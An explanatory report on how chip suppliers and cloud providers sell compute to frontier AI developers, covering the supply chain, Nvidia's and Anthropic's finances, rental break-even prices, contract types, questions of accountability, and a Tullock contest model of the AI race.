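# Selling Compute to AI Developers: How Chip Suppliers and Cloud Providers Profit from the AI Race, and Whether They Are Accountable for It

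## What compute is and who sells it

Compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. A company can buy chips for its own data center or rent time on machines in someone else's. The chips are mostly accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic used in AI. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips are the best known. A compute supplier is any firm that sells accelerators or rents out computing capacity. Its customers include frontier developers (companies that train the most capable models of their time), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

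Demand for compute has made some of its sellers very rich. NVIDIA, for example, reported $107.6 billion of data center revenue for the three months to late October 2026. Critics argue that companies earning this much from frontier AI should be accountable for what their customers build. Suppliers reply that they sell a general-purpose product to lawful buyers, much as a power company does.

### Training a model and running it

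A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers. The developer feeds in text, cut into word fragments, and the model predicts each next fragment. Software measures the error and adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of fragments, the predictions are good, and the developer trains the model further by rewarding useful answers. Running the finished model is called inference. The model produces a response to a user's text, and its parameters don't change.

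Training and inference both consist almost entirely of multiplying large tables of numbers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per fragment of text, and inference takes about two. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. If it runs at 40% of that speed in practice, one chip would need almost 240 years to train the model, and ten thousand chips would need about nine days. A thousand-fragment answer from the same model takes only 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, which is a fraction of a second of arithmetic for one chip.

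Answering users' questions takes a lot of compute in total. OpenAI has around a billion users, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) attributes roughly half of the company's 2025 compute to inference and half to research and training. Epoch AI also estimates that most of the research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than large training runs.

The same accelerator can usually be used for either training or inference, where deployed models earn revenue. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, describes Nvidia's dominance as spreading from training into inference. Nvidia does not report sales for the two uses separately.

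### From a chip design to a training run

A chip passes through half a dozen industries between its design and its use in training a model. One example is Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which the company began shipping in complete racks in the quarter to October 2026.

Nvidia's engineers design the chip's circuits and write the software that programmers use to control them, but Nvidia does not make the chip. It has a large lead among chip designers. Epoch AI estimates, with data running to the end of 2025, that Nvidia's accelerators supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, and that Google's and Amazon's supply much of the rest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing capacity rather than revenue. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million. Peak speed is an imperfect guide to speed in use.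 Nvidia's lead over AMD, the other big American firm selling accelerators on the open market, is even wider by revenue. AMD's whole data center business, including ordinary server processors, took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to w.media's *AMD data center revenue outgrew every other segment in Q2 2026*.

Google and Amazon were chip customers that began designing their own because they wanted something cheaper than Nvidia's product. Both are hyperscalers, as the few very large cloud companies are called. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) rates Google's chip program the most mature of any hyperscaler's. Google develops its chips, called TPUs, with Broadcom, an American chip company that contributes specialized circuitry and helps prepare the design for manufacturing. Gartner (2026) calls Broadcom the front-runner in custom accelerator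 design. In Epoch AI's shipment data for late 2024, a TPU v6e costs about $4,000 and an Nvidia H100 about $25,000, even though the TPU has about nine-tenths of the H100's rated speed. The comparison slightly overstates Google's savings, because the $4,000 is an estimate of what Google pays its suppliers and excludes the cost of its own engineers.

Many other firms have tried to enter the AI chip market. GraphicSpeak's *JPR releases Q2’26 AIP Quarterly Update report* counts 151 companies with more than 290 AI processors, many of them for cars, robots and small devices. Getting a large developer to depend on a new chip is much harder than designing one. Programmers have written AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, for well over a decade, and moving that code to another system takes time and introduces faults. AMD has competitive hardware but still faces this problem. Futurum Group's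 *AMD Q2 FY 2026* treats a mature ROCm, AMD's alternative to CUDA, as the condition for AMD to become more than a second source. Nvidia has also moved from selling chips to selling whole systems, so a rival now has to match its networking as well. The analyst Jon Peddie, quoted by Jon Peddie Research, says "Nvidia will not be easily displaced" and expects many of the start-ups and their investors to be disappointed.

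Nvidia sends the finished design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the circuits layer by layer onto silicon wafers, cuts the wafers into chips, and mounts the chips beside stacks of memory in a single package. TSMC holds 75% of the market for making chips to other companies' designs, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. Samsung has 6% and China's SMIC 5%. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expected TSMC to have 44% in 2026 of a wider market that also includes companies manufacturing their own designs. Neither figure is specific to accelerators, but Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all rely on TSMC, so its share of advanced AI chips is probably well above both.

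A new factory of this class costs tens of billions of dollars, and Samsung's experience suggests that a manufacturer needs more than money. It also needs a high yield, meaning that most of the chips on each wafer work, and it gets there through years of small corrections on real orders. Counterpoint Research identifies better yield on Samsung's newest process, called 2-nanometer, as the key to winning advanced orders. Being early to market has not been enough. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometer products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, months before TSMC's first. But those products were their own laptop and phone processors, and TSMC's share of manufacturing for other companies rose over the following two quarters. Packaging is also a bottleneck, and TSMC is still adding capacity for it.

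TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. These machines fire lasers at droplets of molten tin to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, short enough to print the finest features on a modern chip. Each machine costs well over $100 million. Any company that wants to compete with TSMC in making the most advanced chips has to wait for the same machines.

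The memory in the package comes from three companies. An accelerator repeatedly fetches a model's parameters from memory, and ordinary memory is too slow to keep it busy, so designers use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives South Korea's SK Hynix 50% of this market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%. The order can change quickly. SK Hynix had 64% a year earlier, and Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung overtook it in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of sales to $7.6 billion. These figures are rough because Bernstein inferred them from regional export statistics.

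Server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro then assemble the packaged GPUs into working machines. A Rubin machine is a cabinet holding 72 GPUs with their processors, network switches and liquid cooling, and the GPUs operate almost as one large accelerator.

Most frontier developers rent time on racks that a cloud provider has bought. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) lists Rubin racks already running at Google, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius, which compete with one another for customers. CoreWeave and Nebius are neoclouds, newer companies whose main business is renting out accelerators. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports figures from Synergy Research Group for the third quarter of 2026, when Amazon had 26% of the cloud market, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% and CoreWeave 2%. That market covers every kind of cloud infrastructure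 service, from databases to web hosting. Ownership of accelerators is a better guide to the market for AI alone, and it is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most of any company, because of its own TPUs.

A newcomer to the cloud business must secure land, electricity and a lot of credit before its first customer pays. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects that many recent entrants "will find profitability a huge challenge" and that some will merge. Still, the cloud business is easier to enter than chip manufacturing. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2026, already has 3% of the market, and Anthropic has 2%. Anthropic owns very little of the hardware it uses, but it is on the list because Synergy counts sales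 of services.

The developer is at the end of the chain. OpenAI mostly rents its compute on long-term contracts and uses mainly Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The electrical power of its computing fleet grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Because the chips also improved, Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity grew about seventeenfold. In a training run, each GPU holds one slice of the model, processes its share of the text, and exchanges results with thousands of others before the parameters are next adjusted.

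Frontier developers use less of the world's compute than their prominence suggests. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. Adding the median estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's frontier laboratory brings the total to around 6 million. The world total assumes that chips take three months to go from sale to use, and a longer delay would raise the frontier developers' share. Even so, suppliers have a fair point when they describe accelerators as general-purpose goods, because most of the installed capacity is used for something other than frontier development.

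### One supplier, customers with different aims

A supplier practices customer neutrality when it will sell to any lawful buyer regardless of the buyer's goals. Frontier AI developers have quite different goals but share some suppliers. AMD, for instance, works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to make its software run their models well. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to the general public, and its declared purpose is artificial general intelligence. Meta builds models largely for its own social networks and advertising business. People who had left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic in 2021. In the constitution it publishes for its Claude models, Anthropic describes AI as possibly one of the most dangerous technologies in human history. It justifies building AI anyway by arguing that developers focused on safety should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming regardless.

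Customers other than Anthropic have also called the technology dangerous. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies have kept expanding their use of compute, which suppliers have continued to provide.

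Some suppliers sell to their direct rivals. Google, which owns DeepMind and a stake in Anthropic, began supplying TPUs to Anthropic, an outside customer, in 2026. SpaceX trains its own models and rents spare data center capacity to Anthropic and Google. Its chief executive, Musk, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

Suppliers can argue that if they sold only to developers whose philosophy they shared, they would be choosing who gets to build AI, and that nobody appointed them to do that. Critics point out that, in practice, a developer's own warnings about its product do not affect its ability to buy the compute to build it.

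### Moral, legal and strategic accountability

People who want compute suppliers "held accountable" may mean quite different things, and a reply that refutes one charge can fail to answer another. Suppose a cloud provider rents ten thousand accelerators to a developer, and criminals later use the developer's model to break into a hospital's computers.

A provider is morally accountable if it shares the blame for the harm. That depends on what it knew about the developer or could easily have found out, how much its machines contributed to the harm, and what else it could reasonably have done. A provider that read credible warnings about the model and renewed the contract anyway is more to blame than one that had no reason to worry, even if the law treats them identically.

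A provider is legally accountable if someone can sue, fine or prosecute it. The hospital would need a legal claim against the company that owned the machines, not just against the criminals or the developer. A company can be to blame without being liable, and the reverse is also possible. The provider that ignored the warnings might face no legal claim. A chip seller that ships to a forbidden destination violates export controls, the laws that forbid such sales or require a license for them, even if the buyer only wants to forecast the weather.

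Strategic accountability concerns whether a supplier answers for the effects of its sales on national security and on the pace of the race between developers. The question can arise even when no sale has directly harmed anyone. A supplier could sell only to careful, law-abiding customers and still, by equipping all of them at once, leave each with less time to test its models before a competitor releases the next one. It could also strengthen a rival state's industry through sales that were legal at the time. The strength of such criticism depends on how much compute drives AI progress and on whether another seller would have filled the same orders. The criticism usually comes from governments, which can change the rules for future sales without proving that a past sale harmed anyone.

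## How compute sellers earn their money

A chip supplier collects its money soon after it delivers the hardware. A cloud provider buys that hardware and recovers the cost by renting it out over several years. A chip supplier can therefore profit from a boom even if its customers end up losing money. However, Nvidia has recently taken on obligations that would make a slump expensive for it too.

### Nvidia's accounts

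In the three months to October 25, 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, about double that of a year earlier. Manufacturing, memory, packaging and assembly cost it roughly $29 billion, which left a gross margin of 74.8% of revenue. Operating expenses, such as engineers' pay, took another $9.2 billion. That left operating income (profit before interest and tax) of $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue.

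Few manufacturers earn margins as high as Nvidia's. It can charge about four times what its products cost to make because buyers have few good alternatives. Designing a chip also costs the same however many Nvidia sells, which helps explain why its operating expenses rose 57% over the year while its revenue rose 103%. Compared with the previous quarter, revenue rose by $19.6 billion and operating income by $13.8 billion, so about 70 cents of each extra dollar of revenue became operating income.

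Hyperscalers accounted for $48.7 billion of Nvidia's $89.0 billion in data center revenue in the quarter to July 2026, according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. The rest came from smaller clouds, AI companies, other businesses and governments. At the end of that quarter, customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion, equal to 60 days of sales, up from 45 days a quarter earlier because Nvidia gave some large customers longer to pay. Two months is still a short wait, and if the machines later sit idle, the buyer bears the loss.

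To have chips to sell, Nvidia must promise to buy parts years in advance. These supply commitments have grown much faster than its sales. They stood at $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to a copy of Nvidia's results on Boardroom Alpha. *엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등…삼성·하이닉스 협상력 강화* (박, 2026) reports that they had reached $279 billion by July 2026 and $390 billion by October. Most of the recent growth is for memory, which is scarce. The commitments also cover manufacturing capacity and simpler parts. For example, Nvidia has signed agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to expand production of substrates, the thin boards that connect a chip to the rest of the machine.

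At the October rate of production, $390 billion would pay for more than three years of everything Nvidia makes. Committing that much makes sense only if sales keep growing quickly, and Nvidia expects them to. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that management forecasts growth of about 75% in the fiscal year to January 2028. If orders stalled instead, Nvidia would still have to pay for the memory. It has already had a smaller loss of this kind, a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 on the H20, a chip for China that new export rules left without buyers. Memory is easier to repurpose than a finished chip, but Nvidia would be trying to resell it when other buyers didn't want it either.

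Nvidia also bears some risk when demand is strong. Memory has become more expensive, and 박 reports that Nvidia cannot easily raise the price of orders it has already agreed. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the quarter to January 2027. On forecast revenue of $130 billion, that drop of about 3.4 percentage points would reduce its gross profit by $4.4 billion. Nvidia plans to pass the higher costs on in new orders, and its margins are high enough to absorb them until then.

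### The break-even price of renting out an accelerator

A cloud provider has to recover the price of each machine an hour at a time. Its break-even rental price is:

**capital cost ÷ (hours of life × utilization) + running cost per hour**

Utilization is the share of hours for which a customer pays. Suppose an accelerator costs $50,000 installed, lasts five years and has a paying customer 80% of the time. The provider sells 35,040 of the 43,800 hours in those five years, so capital alone costs it about $1.43 per hour sold.

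Nvidia's newest systems cost much more than that. Nvidia expects each generation of its hardware at a planned Ohio campus to include about 1.5 million GPUs and to bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. That is $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, presumably including a share of the processors and network switches around it. This is only a rough guide to current prices, since the first buildings will not be ready until the fiscal year ending in January 2029. It also excludes land, buildings and power supply, so a provider's full capital cost would be higher. The table shows the capital cost per hour sold.

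| Life and utilization | $50,000 per accelerator | $100,000 | $133,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years, 80% | $1.43 | $2.85 | $3.80 |
| 3 years, 80% | $2.38 | $4.76 | $6.33 |
| 5 years, 50% | $2.28 | $4.57 | $6.07 |
| 3 years, 50% | $3.81 | $7.61 | $10.12 |

Cutting the life to three years raises the cost by two-thirds, and cutting utilization to 50% raises it by 60%. If both happen, the provider needs to charge more than two and a half times the original price.

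Running costs matter much less. The Ohio campus is to have about 4.25 gigawatts of power. If that supplies the 1.5 million GPUs, each accounts for about 2.8 kilowatts, including cooling and everything else on the site. At an assumed price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about 20 cents per GPU per hour. Staff and repairs add something, but the provider has already spent most of the money by the time the first customer arrives. In a glut, a provider is therefore better off renting out idle machines at any price above the running cost than leaving them empty, so competition could push prices far below the level at which anyone recovers the capital.

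The formula above leaves out interest, which also raises the break-even price. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) gives one current rate for this kind of borrowing. A provider that borrowed $100,000 at 9% and repaid it in five equal annual payments would pay about $25,700 a year. At 80% utilization, this would raise the capital cost per hour from $2.85 to $3.67.

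The accelerator's useful life is the hardest number to estimate. The chip may work for many years, but Nvidia releases a better one about every year, and Kerravala lists the next designs as Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. A provider that rents out the same $100,000 accelerator at its five-year break-even price of $2.85 plus running costs recovers $60,000 in the first three years. If newer chips then force it to halve the capital part of its price, it recovers only $20,000 in the remaining two years and loses $20,000 overall.

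### On-demand, reserved and take-or-pay contracts

Cloud contracts differ mainly in who pays for idle hours. A customer that rents on demand pays by the hour or second and can stop at any time. The provider charges more for this because it bears all the risk that the machine sits idle. A customer with a reserved contract books capacity for a fixed term, often one to three years, at a lower price. Some reserved contracts let the customer cancel or cut back, usually at a cost. A take-or-pay contract doesn't allow this, so the customer pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. Providers want a take-or-pay contract before they build a data center for one large developer.

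The break-even formula shows why the prices differ. Under a five-year take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for every hour, including idle ones, so the provider can recover the capital cost of a $100,000 accelerator by charging $2.28 an hour. A provider that rents out the same machine on demand, and expects to find customers half the time, must charge $4.57.

Anthropic's accounts provide some evidence that buyers pay for flexibility. In October 2026 the company published its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, and in November it added its third-quarter results. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion that quarter on compute under short-term commitments. The company said this compute cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year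 contracts. This spending was the main reason Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Some of the extra cost probably reflects the shortage of compute in 2026 and might shrink if supply caught up.

A long contract still leaves the provider with some risk. A three-year take-or-pay contract at $3 an hour, after running costs, brings in about $79,000 per accelerator. If the machine cost $100,000, the provider must earn the other $21,000 by renting it out in years four and five. An exit clause can matter even more than the contract's length. According to InterCapital, Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, as first disclosed in May 2026, was worth up to $45 billion over three years, but either side could leave on 90 days' notice. At $1.25 billion a month, the notice period guaranteed less than $4 billion.

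A supplier's backlog is the revenue that customers have contracted to pay but the supplier has not yet earned. OpenAI made up a large part of the industry's backlog at the end of 2025. Microsoft reported a commercial backlog of $625 billion in December 2025 and attributed about 45% of it to OpenAI. Oracle reported $523 billion in November, more than half of which would come from a single OpenAI contract that the Wall Street Journal put at about $300 billion. Amazon's cloud business ended the year with $244 billion, after signing a $38 billion contract with OpenAI. CoreWeave had about $67 billion, and its contracts with OpenAI were worth up to $22.4 billion. Google's cloud business had $240 billion.

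Those figures are now about a year old, and Anthropic's contracts alone suggest they may have changed considerably. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that by October 2026 Anthropic had pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud business, which Rijo puts at $121.3 billion after the November amendment, equals half of that business's backlog at the end of 2025. After subtracting Google's share and up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX, Amazon and Microsoft together appear to account for roughly $155 billion of the October total.

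A backlog this concentrated is less secure than its size implies. A provider with a thousand customers can lose a few without much trouble, but one that has built its data centers for OpenAI or Anthropic depends on that company being able to pay, mostly with money from sales the developer has not yet made.

### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Press reports published over about three weeks put Anthropic's compute commitments at between $475 billion and $901 billion. The totals differ mostly because they include different things.

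Kahn's figure of at least $475 billion counts purchases from cloud providers. Adding Anthropic's chip leases brings it to as much as $750 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a total of $542–567 billion, made up of $417 billion in contracts starting in 2026 and 2027 and $125–150 billion in contracts starting between 2028 and 2031. Forlini describes the $417 billion as a deal that Anthropic signed on December 31, 2025. That seems unlikely, because the $417 billion covers contracts with various providers lasting from one to 20 years. December 31 is probably just the date of an accounting table. If so, the total could miss some deals signed in 2026, which would help explain why it is so low.

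Analysts reached the figure of about $800 billion by adding up the S-1's commitments partner by partner. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, includes about $161 billion for five-year leases on Google's TPUs through Broadcom and about $115 billion for Google's cloud. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Forlini reports $125.2 billion of five-year lease payments, excluding interest, for Anthropic Direct, Anthropic's plan to run its own data centers on leased chips. Repaying that amount over five years at 9% interest would take almost exactly $161 billion, so Parekh's figure may well cover the same leases with interest included.

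The $895.4 billion is Anthropic's own total, which it left blank in the October filing and supplied on November 2. According to Rijo, it covers purchase commitments and leases that Anthropic signed both up to and after September 30, 2026, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The commitment to Google's cloud rose by $6.8 billion in the week between the filings. Smaller contracts and other recent deals presumably account for the remaining gap of nearly $90 billion between Anthropic's total and the analysts'. A further amendment on November 10 raised Anthropic's total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

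Anthropic could avoid some of this bill. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), an investor's note based on press reports, attributes about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion to contracts that either party can end or that depend on conditions not yet met. The remaining $680 billion or so looks firm.

The payments also stretch over almost two decades. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion equals $68 billion a year, slightly less than the first year's payments. From late 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average about $117 billion a year.

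Whether Anthropic can afford this depends on its growth. Parekh calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. To keep the ratio at 48 cents with a bill of $117 billion, it would need annual revenue of about $244 billion, or 3.6 times its third-quarter rate. That is conceivable, since its revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September. But growth slowed to 47% in the latest quarter, and the company expects it to keep slowing.

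Anthropic has committed to spend far more than its customers have committed to pay it. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Many of its contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic's backlog was about $10.8 billion, a little over 1% of what it has since committed to spend.

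This mismatch arises partly because a cloud provider must spend billions of dollars on a data center before Anthropic can use it, and its lenders want to see a contract first. Compute is also scarce, so a developer that insisted on an easy exit could lose the capacity to a competitor. But Anthropic doesn't have to build anything specifically for a business that uses Claude, and that business can often switch to a rival's model by changing some software. If Anthropic demanded a five-year commitment from everyone, many customers would buy from OpenAI or Google instead. Anthropic has begun offering discounts to businesses that accept non-cancelable contracts with a minimum spend, but these contracts are still a small part of its sales.

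At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had to arrange compute years before knowing how much revenue it would produce, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic would lose customers to competitors if it ordered too little, and could be unable to pay if it ordered too much. Amodei said the company planned around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of the outcomes it considered possible. Anthropic has since signed many of its largest contracts, including those with SpaceX, and its forecast has presumably changed with them.

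### Who loses if demand falls

Some businesses already doubt that AI is worth what they spend on it. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain. Of the companies that reported on AI cost savings, 40% put them below 10%. Sales have grown a great deal since the article appeared in June. Still, suppose businesses cut their AI spending by a third.

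Most of them could do so at little cost, and it would hurt the developers first. Anthropic would lose a third of its revenue from these customers while its take-or-pay bills stayed the same. If its total revenue fell by a third, compute that cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue would cost 72 cents. It could run fewer experiments, but it would still owe money for the idle machines. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, which would cover almost two years of payments at the coming year's rate.

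Cloud providers would keep collecting payments as long as their customers could pay. If a developer ran out of money, its provider would have to find new tenants for a huge number of accelerators in a market already full of idle ones. The provider might do better to accept lower payments than to force the developer into bankruptcy, so even a take-or-pay contract could be renegotiated. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have other profitable businesses to cover such a loss, but a neocloud that borrowed heavily to serve two or three developers might not survive it.

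Lenders are exposed to the same fall in rental prices because their collateral is often the chips. In June 2026, Augment Pulse described a debt deal of roughly $36 billion that Apollo and Blackstone were arranging but had not confirmed as complete. Under the plan, a company created for the deal would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, and Broadcom would protect the senior lenders against part of any fall in the chips' value. Broadcom has also agreed to finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent. Rijo reports that the 9% interest on this financing accumulates instead of being paid in cash, so Broadcom might not know for years whether it has made a profit.

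In a slump, Nvidia would keep the money from chips it had already sold, but its new orders would shrink and it would still have to meet its supply commitments. It has also guaranteed some of its customers' obligations. Fortune (2026) puts the maximum exposure at $108.5 billion, nearly all of it for the Ohio campus, where OpenAI is to lease the capacity. That exposure begins in stages from fiscal 2029 and declines as OpenAI pays its rent, so a slump in 2027 would not trigger the full amount. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. That is about seven quarters of operating income at the October rate, but a slump would reduce that income and make the commitments harder to use.

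The memory makers would have better protection than most, at least for a while, because Nvidia has promised to keep buying from them. In July 2026 Nvidia's schedule showed supply commitments of $88 billion for the fiscal year to January 2029 and only $6 billion for the year after. Nvidia has since added more. Kerravala reports that its agreements now run to the end of the decade, but a memory factory built for these orders would last well beyond that.

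## Why a seller can profit whichever developer wins

Nvidia has little reason to prefer one winner of the AI race, although it could do badly if a single developer pulled far ahead. It shows little interest in its customers' plans for AI, but it looks closely at who they are and whose chips they use. It cares a great deal whether the race continues. Its share price fell when leading developers proposed slowing down, and its chief executive publicly argued against them. Commentators often treat these three questions as one when they say that a company like Nvidia doesn't care about the race because it sells to everyone in it.

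### The Tullock contest

A standard economic model of such a race is the Tullock contest, which the economist Gordon Tullock described in 1980. Several rivals compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) describes these efforts as costly and irreversible, so the losers pay too. Here the effort is spending on compute. If a developer spends x, all developers together spend X, and the prize is worth V, the developer's expected profit is:

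**V × (x/X) − x**

Each developer raises its spending until one more dollar would add only a dollar to its expected winnings. In mathematical terms, V(X − x)/X² = 1. With n equal rivals, each spends X/n, and solving for the total gives:

**X = (n − 1)V/n**

The table applies this to a prize of $1,000 billion.

| Equal rivals | Each spends | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $250 billion | $500 billion |
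| 3 | $222 billion | $667 billion |
| 5 | $160 billion | $800 billion |
| 10 | $90 billion | $900 billion |

The seller earns the same revenue whichever developer wins. With five rivals, $640 billion of the $800 billion comes from developers that go on to lose. Revenue rises with the number of rivals, and it rises most when there are few. Adding a third rival raises it by $167 billion, while going from five to ten raises it by $100 billion.

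Rivals may also value the prize differently. A developer with a billion users can earn more from a better model than one with few customers. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives a general solution, from which it follows that total spending is (n − 1) divided by the sum of 1/V for every rival that takes part. For two rivals this simplifies to:

**X = V₁V₂/(V₁ + V₂)**

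If one developer values the prize at $1,000 billion and the other at $250 billion, the first spends $160 billion and the second $40 billion, for a total of $200 billion. The first would have spent $250 billion against an equal rival. A weak rival is therefore bad for the seller because it buys little and lets the leader spend less.

Some potential rivals don't take part. If two developers each value the prize at $1,000 billion, a third will spend nothing unless it values the prize at more than $500 billion. At $600 billion it would join, but total spending would rise only from $500 billion to about $545 billion. So the seller gains when more developers compete, and gains most if they are closely matched.

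### What the model leaves out

In the model, total spending doesn't depend on the price of compute. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) includes a cost per unit of effort, which here corresponds to that price. If every developer pays the same price, each developer's share of the compute equals its share of total spending. Doubling the price halves the compute everyone buys but leaves their chances of winning and their total spending unchanged. A seller in the model would therefore make the most profit by selling very few chips at an enormous price. Nvidia is instead trying to make as many chips as it can. Real developers have limited money, and they would switch to Google or AMD if the price were high enough.

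The model also assumes that compute is useful only for beating rivals, so a developer with no rivals buys none. In reality, a lone developer would still need a huge number of accelerators to serve paying users. Frontier developers account for well under half of the world's installed AI compute. The race therefore explains only part of Nvidia's sales, and the model can't show how large that part is.

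The prize may also shrink as rivals join, because developers cut prices to compete for customers. More developers therefore help the seller only if the prize doesn't shrink too much. Five developers competing for a prize of $600 billion would together spend $480 billion, slightly less than two developers would spend competing for $1,000 billion.

### How Nvidia supports smaller buyers

Nvidia's conduct broadly fits the model's prediction that a seller wants many strong buyers. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares the company to a central bank that props up customers to expand its market beyond the technology giants. Neoclouds don't usually build frontier models, but they give developers an alternative to renting compute from Google, Amazon or Microsoft. They also make Nvidia less dependent on those three companies.

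Contest theory offers a loose parallel. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) studies two rivals with different costs who compete on several fronts. It finds that an organizer who wants to maximize total effort, and is allowed to treat the rivals differently, should give the weaker one a head start, though the best head start is sometimes zero. Nvidia has a similar effect when it gives a smaller buyer credit or an early delivery, although it doesn't set the rules of the AI race.

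Nvidia has also cultivated governments as buyers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been telling them since at least early 2024 that every country should have its own AI infrastructure. In August 2025 Nvidia said it expected more than $20 billion from such national projects that fiscal year, over twice as much as the year before. These buyers are particularly useful to Nvidia because many want computing capacity at home whether or not they can ever compete with OpenAI.

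*Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) divides Nvidia's $107.6 billion of data center revenue in the October quarter into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from other buyers. The other buyers' share fell from 45.3% to 44.1% in one quarter, which Tunguz, a venture capitalist, connects with tighter financing terms from Nvidia. The change is small, and sales to these buyers still grew by about 18%. The split also doesn't show which developers use the chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent many of theirs from hyperscalers.

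### Who gets the scarce chips

When chips are scarce, Nvidia can influence how many strong buyers there are by deciding whose orders to fill. If it sold to the highest bidder, the hyperscalers could probably outbid most neoclouds. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* reports that Huang has always closely watched how the company distributes chips among its cloud customers. Le Fil IA's *Nvidia garde la main sur l'attribution de ses puces aux clouds d'IA* (2026), an automated summary of the same article, adds that he needs to keep some clouds loyal to Nvidia rather than to AMD or Google's TPUs.

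Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that a neocloud must now tell Nvidia who its customers are and how much capacity each one needs before it gets any chips, and that Nvidia can take the chips back if the data center runs late. Faisal also relies on The Information's reporting, and Nvidia has not published these terms. The terms have innocent explanations. Chips are no use in a warehouse while the data center is unfinished, and two neoclouds might both be ordering chips to serve the same developer.

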